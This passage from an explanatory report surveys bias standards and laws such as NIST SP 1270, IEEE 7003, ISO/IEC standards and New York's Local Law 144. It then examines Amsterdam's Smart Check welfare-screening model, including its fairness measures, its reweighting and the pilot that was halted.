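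Schwartz and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the furniture chain. A team measures "employment suitability" by productivity, lost hours and time spent in earlier jobs, and adds distance from work as an input. Distance may then count against people from certain neighbourhoods, and time in earlier jobs may count against people who couldn't find reliable transport. They also warn that past medical costs underpredict the needs of groups with poor access to care. They recommend rejecting a system outright, instead of trying to remove its bias, when it rests on pseudoscience or spurious correlations.

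On human bias, they warn that awareness doesn't guarantee control. This fits the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, in which a reminder did little to reduce bias. Most of their suggestions therefore concern the organisation:

- Developers defend their methods to colleagues from varied backgrounds and professions, who are free to challenge them.
- The team lists its institution's assumptions and compares them with the expectations of the people the system will affect.
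- A specific team or person, such as a chief model risk officer, is responsible for managing bias.
- The organisation repeats its impact assessment as the system changes, and watches for undue influence from the technical staff under assessment.

They offer these as promising practices, each with its own pitfalls, and not as a proven cure.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is also voluntary, includes fairness and the management of harmful bias among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction didn't mention SP 1270, but part of SP 1270's advice now conflicts with federal policy, because it recommends diversity, equity and inclusion in development teams as a way to manage bias. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework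 for public comment, called the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0.

### IEEE and ISO/IEC standards

IEEE, an international association of engineers, has a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024. Its central tool is a "bias profile", a record that a team keeps throughout a system's life. The team documents whom the system might affect, how well the data represent them, what risks of bias it has identified and how it has responded. It also states which uses it has designed and tested the system for. A team that did this conscientiously would have several chances to question its target.

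ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes how human thinking, data and engineering decisions can introduce bias, and how to measure it, but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) describes techniques for treating "unwanted bias" in models that predict a category or a number. The word "unwanted" is necessary because ISO defines bias as a systematic difference in treatment, which can be fair. Emory and Grossman (2026) cite this definition in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*.

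ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses the effects on people. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. A certificate is evidence of a working process, but it doesn't establish that first-year sales are a good measure of an employee.

Customers can make any of these standards binding by writing it into a contract. But under the AI Act, only "harmonised" European standards, whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal, allow a provider to presume that it has met the legal requirements.

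### New York City's hiring audits

New York City regulates the results of a model instead. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two:

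impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group.

If the furniture chain's model selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to correct a low one. Federal guidelines that Schwartz and colleagues cite generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

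The auditor doesn't need to know what the model predicts. The chain could publish good ratios for both its sales model and its retention model without revealing which was better at finding good employees.

Discrimination law can apply to the choice of target, but usually only after people have been harmed. Emory and Grossman explain that American courts recognise both intentional discrimination and "disparate impact", in which a neutral practice has discriminatory effects. An employer facing a disparate-impact claim generally has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Under federal guidelines issued in 1978, measures such as production rate and length of service are acceptable if the employer can show that they matter in the particular job. The chain's two targets are close to these measures. A court could therefore make the chain justify its choice, but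 somebody would first have to find a disparity and sue. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

### Who would have questioned the spending target?

In the invented health example, the programme admitted 28% of group A and 10% of group B because the health system spent less on people in group B than on people in group A with the same need. Under New York's method, group B's impact ratio would be 10/28, or about 0.36. That would attract attention, but the provider could answer that people in group B had lower predicted spending, and the auditor wouldn't have to ask whether spending measured need.

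The method could also miss the problem completely. Suppose people in group B are sicker, with need spread evenly from 0 to 125 instead of 0 to 100. At 0.8 per unit of need, their spending ranges from 0 to 100, as in group A. The programme now admits 28% of each group, and the impact ratio is a perfect 1. Yet a person in group B must have a need of at least 90 to get help, compared with 72 for a person in group A.

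Article 10 would cover the model only if it counted as high-risk. It generally would if a public authority used it to decide who was eligible for healthcare services, and it might if it were a medical device. A private hospital's model might meet neither condition. If Article 10 did apply, the provider would have to state what the spending data were supposed to measure and examine them for discriminatory bias.

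A provider might try to avoid the question by saying the model was meant to predict cost, much as UnitedHealth did in defending its algorithm. That would be difficult if the provider had advertised the model as a way to find the sickest patients, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional material.

| Rule | Legal force | Would someone have had to ask whether spending measures need? |
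|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably, though a stated assumption might be enough |
| NIST SP 1270 | Voluntary | No, but it recommends the question and warns against this target |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Voluntary | Only if the organisation adopted it, and then probably |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 and TS 12791 | Voluntary | No, though they could prompt the question |
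| New York City's Local Law 144 | Binding, for hiring and promotion | No |

### Legal duties and paperwork

The best argument for a legal duty is that voluntary checks are easy to skip. Rotterdam's developers wrote a test for bias in their welfare model, but the city never ran it. A duty could also help developers who have doubts, such as the team that failed to talk its leaders out of a fraud model, because a manager can dismiss a colleague's objection more easily than a legal requirement.

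Outsiders can also test written assumptions. If the provider of the spending model had to state its assumption that spending reflected need equally well in both groups, a regulator could ask for a comparison with diagnoses. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain such documents through the authority that supervises the system if they need them for their work.

Critics object that organisations will produce the documents and change nothing. A provider that assesses its own compliance can copy a standard sentence about its assumptions into every file. The EU's legislators cited a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected" when they amended the Act and allowed smaller companies to submit simplified documentation.

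New York's experience partly supports the critics. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that their tools fall outside it. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

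These findings suggest that a duty to write something down achieves little if nobody checks it. But they concern a narrow, weakly enforced law that never required employers to justify a target. They don't show that Article 10 will fail, and nobody can measure its effects before it applies. A regulator could make point (d) more demanding by asking for evidence for each main assumption. For the spending model, a table showing how ill the patients in each group were at the same score would be enough to start with.

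## Amsterdam's welfare model: the safeguards tried together

Amsterdam adopted many of these safeguards before any law required them. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Over the next four years it assessed the risks, consulted outsiders and welfare recipients, chose a type of model that people can read, tested it for bias and ran a limited pilot, after which it abandoned the project. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists several versions of the model, along with its code and technical documents.

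### The aims and the target

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story first published by MIT Technology Review. The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's initial check.

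Amsterdam hoped to investigate fewer applications, find errors in a larger share of those it did, and avoid bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, ahead of catching fraudsters, because people who receive too much have to repay the excess.

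These aims could have led to different targets. A team that cared most about debt might have predicted how much each applicant would later owe. Amsterdam's team chose a yes/no target, "investigation-worthy", which does not distinguish an error that would leave someone owing €1,000 from one that would leave them owing €10,000.

The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. The 15 inputs included a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

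According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, when the model flagged an application, one employee would check whether it needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

### Two weaknesses in the training data

The city acknowledged that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Suppose an applicant's bank statements show regular deposits that turn out to be gifts and don't affect the benefit. One investigator might call the application investigation-worthy because the deposits needed explaining, while another might say it wasn't because the applicant was entitled to the benefit. The model would learn from whichever answer the city had recorded. The city's bias tests relied on the same kind of judgement, so they couldn't settle which investigator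 was right.

The second weakness was the mix of cases in the training data. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The city had trained the model on people it had already chosen to investigate (the problem of selective labels), but planned to use it on every applicant.

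### The Participation Council's objection

Most of the reviewers approved, including the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. The city also had general rules for its algorithms. The regional audit office examined these rules in 2023 and found that they adequately covered 49 of 61 relevant risks, according to the city executive's reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023).

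In late 2021, city staff presented the model to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The staff explained the model's inputs and the bias analysis. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists the council's reasons. Members thought it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of risk, and they objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. They also thought the model processed too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and their letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. This last objection would apply even to an unbiased model, although caseworkers were already reading every application.

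The developers removed age and several other inputs, then continued the project. Citizens improved the list of inputs, and Openresearch.amsterdam credits them with a crucial role in the model's development. But the council had advised the city to drop the project and had no power to make it do so. Elected city councillors had little influence either. They learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to begin.

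### Four measures and two answers

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

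These comparisons use the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. The city chose this measure of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The groups compare differently on other measures. The table scales the results Lighthouse Reports published for the original model to 1,000 people in each group.

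| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, investigation-worthy | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, not investigation-worthy | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, investigation-worthy | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, not investigation-worthy | 393 | 226 |

Four measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 346/1,000 = 35% | 531/1,000 = 53% | Non-Dutch |
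| False positive rate | 137/530 = 26% | 177/403 = 44% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 137/1,000 = 14% | 177/1,000 = 18% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 137/346 = 40% | 177/531 = 33% | Dutch |

Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, the model was much more likely to flag those who weren't Dutch. But its flags were more often mistaken when the applicant was Dutch. An official who looked only at the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were mistaken, could have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

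The city's measure, the false positive share, also made the gap look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants had a false positive share 1.3 times that of Dutch applicants, but a false positive rate 1.7 times as high. The ratios differ because the false positive share divides by everyone in the group, including people who did need investigating, and such people made up a larger proportion of the non-Dutch group.

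### Why the measures can't all be equal

The share of a group that is investigation-worthy is its base rate. It was 47% for the Dutch applicants in the table and 60% for the others. Two equations connect the measures:

false positive share = flag rate × false discovery rate

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

Suppose a model wrongly flags some people, and two groups with different base rates have the same flag rate and the same false discovery rate. By the first equation, the groups also have the same false positive share. By the second, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate. The four measures therefore can't all be equal across the two groups. The dispute over COMPAS had a similar cause.

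The second equation also limits what the city could achieve with its own measure. Even if the city had cut the false positive share to 13.7% in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

Reducing bias by one definition does not always increase it by another, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing this as a game of whack-a-mole. Suppose the city had ignored a random fifth of its flags for non-Dutch applicants. Their flag rate would have fallen from 53% to 42%, their false positive rate from 44% to 35% and their false positive share from 18% to 14%. All three would have moved closer to the Dutch figures, and the gap in false discovery rates would not have grown, because the non-Dutch rate would have stayed at 33%. This would still be a bad policy, since it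 treats people differently by nationality and would miss about 71 more investigation-worthy applications per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants.

### The caseworkers' own bias

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, the opposite of the model's pattern.

Selective labels could explain why a model trained on the results of past investigations had the opposite bias from the caseworkers who chose whom to investigate. If caseworkers are too suspicious of Dutch applicants, more of their investigations of Dutch people find nothing. A smaller share of the Dutch cases in the training data is then investigation-worthy, even if the two groups are equally honest. A model trained on these cases would learn to associate non-Dutch applicants with risk because caseworkers had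 been harder on the Dutch. The benefits office's wider search made one group look better in a similar way.

The same reasoning would explain the reversal for men and women, but nobody has shown that this happened. Differences in the applications could also have contributed.

### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, so they turned to reweighting, which changes how much each training case counts without changing its label or inputs. In a common version, developers take each combination of group and label, calculate how many cases it would have if the label were unrelated to group membership, and divide that number by the actual number to get the weight.

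Suppose a city has 1,000 training cases, 800 from people with a Western nationality and 200 from people with a non-Western one. Half of the cases are investigation-worthy, so if nationality made no difference, half of each group would be.

| Training cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 360 | 400 | 1.11 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 440 | 400 | 0.91 |
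| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 140 | 100 | 0.71 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 100 | 1.67 |

During training, a mistake on a non-Western applicant with nothing wrong now counts 1.67 times as much as before, while missing one who warrants investigation counts only 0.71 times as much. Inputs that were useful mainly because they revealed nationality lose their value. Scoring a new application still doesn't require the applicant's nationality. These figures are invented, but Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four kinds of case in the same directions.

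Developers can't tell from reweighting whether the original difference was real. If investigators had mislabelled non-Western applicants, the new weights might offset some of those labelling mistakes. But if those applicants did make more errors, perhaps because the forms were hard to understand, the new weights would train the model to ignore a real difference. A city might still prefer that for fairness, but that would be a value judgement.

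The method worked by the city's measure, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city didn't notice because it hadn't checked whether applicants had children.

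Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat people with a migration background fairly on average and still be unfair to women among them, or to migrant women in certain parts of the city. A team that checks one characteristic at a time won't find this, and checking every combination leaves very small groups.

### The pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts of the exact months differ. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

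The bias now ran the other way, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the model was no more effective than the people it was meant to replace.

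Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the city's final evaluation found the model apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of effectiveness is more convincing because they published their data, while the platform gives no figures. But their comparison with caseworkers has a weakness. The Pulitzer Center story says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse's description of its methods says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse's description is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' decisions on earlier applications, which may have been easier or harder to judge.

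### What went wrong

The most likely reason for the extra investigations is that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. The model was trained on data in which most people were investigation-worthy, so it greatly overestimated how many new applicants were. Suppose 30 of 1,000 new applications need investigating, and the model has the same error rates as for Dutch applicants in the earlier table. It would correctly flag 13 applications and wrongly flag about 250. The real number of wrong flags was probably lower, because most applicants are easier to clear than people a caseworker has already found suspicious. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

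The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting might have overcorrected, but the same model had looked balanced on the earlier applications, so something else must have differed in the pilot. The applicants may have changed, or the staff who checked the flags may have applied a different standard.

Chance may also explain the reversal. Suppose equal numbers of women and men had applied, and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, as in the real pilot. But a model that treated men and women identically would produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five. The reversal in the pilot is well established, but Lighthouse's published account gives no margins of error, so we can't conclude that it is a lasting property of the model.

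The journalists' data have other limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and returned only totals. This let outsiders check a model they otherwise couldn't have, but they had to trust the city's figures. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely matched the city's internal reports. However, the city couldn't recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse also doesn't say which of the city's datasets produced the Dutch and non-Dutch figures in the tables above. About half the people in those figures were investigation-worthy, so they can't represent ordinary applicants.

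### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about a year to improve it. De Zwart advised the city to end the project, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown the model was useful enough to justify that risk. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

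The safeguards arguably succeeded. The city found bias before the pilot, tested its correction on real applications, and stopped after about 1,600 of them, whereas Rotterdam used its model for years. But the tests didn't stop Smart Check automatically. The team running it wanted to continue, and an elected alderman overruled them, partly because he expected trouble defending a biased algorithm in public. The safeguards provided the evidence for his decision, but a different alderman might have given the team its extra year.

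De Zwart draws the opposite lesson. He thinks the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend on an idea that was wrong from the start. He also argues that governments shouldn't use data on past behaviour to judge future behaviour they can't predict. That applies only loosely to Smart Check, which looked for errors in applications people had already submitted. His point about usefulness is stronger. If the model finds errors no more often than caseworkers do, it is hard to justify even a small risk of discrimination. He suggested the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

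Amnesty International instead called in June 2026 for a ban on risk profiling algorithms in government, according to *Amnesty International* (van Trigt, 2026), an article in the Dutch magazine Binnenlands Bestuur. Many benefit recipients may agree. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who don't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly. Officials who design safeguards that would reassure themselves may therefore fail to reassure the people they assess.

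After stopping the model, the city went back to its caseworkers, so bias remained in the process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this was also a decision, and that de Zwart's worries about layered biases apply to people too. The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. A model repeats its mistakes more uniformly than people do, but that doesn't excuse ignoring the caseworkers' mistakes. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

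The city has been slower to examine its caseworkers for bias than it was to test the model. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the city council apparently from 2024, Groot Wassink proposed random checks, in addition to those staff make when something looks suspicious, to see whether bias plays a part. By June 2025, the city had postponed its promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times.
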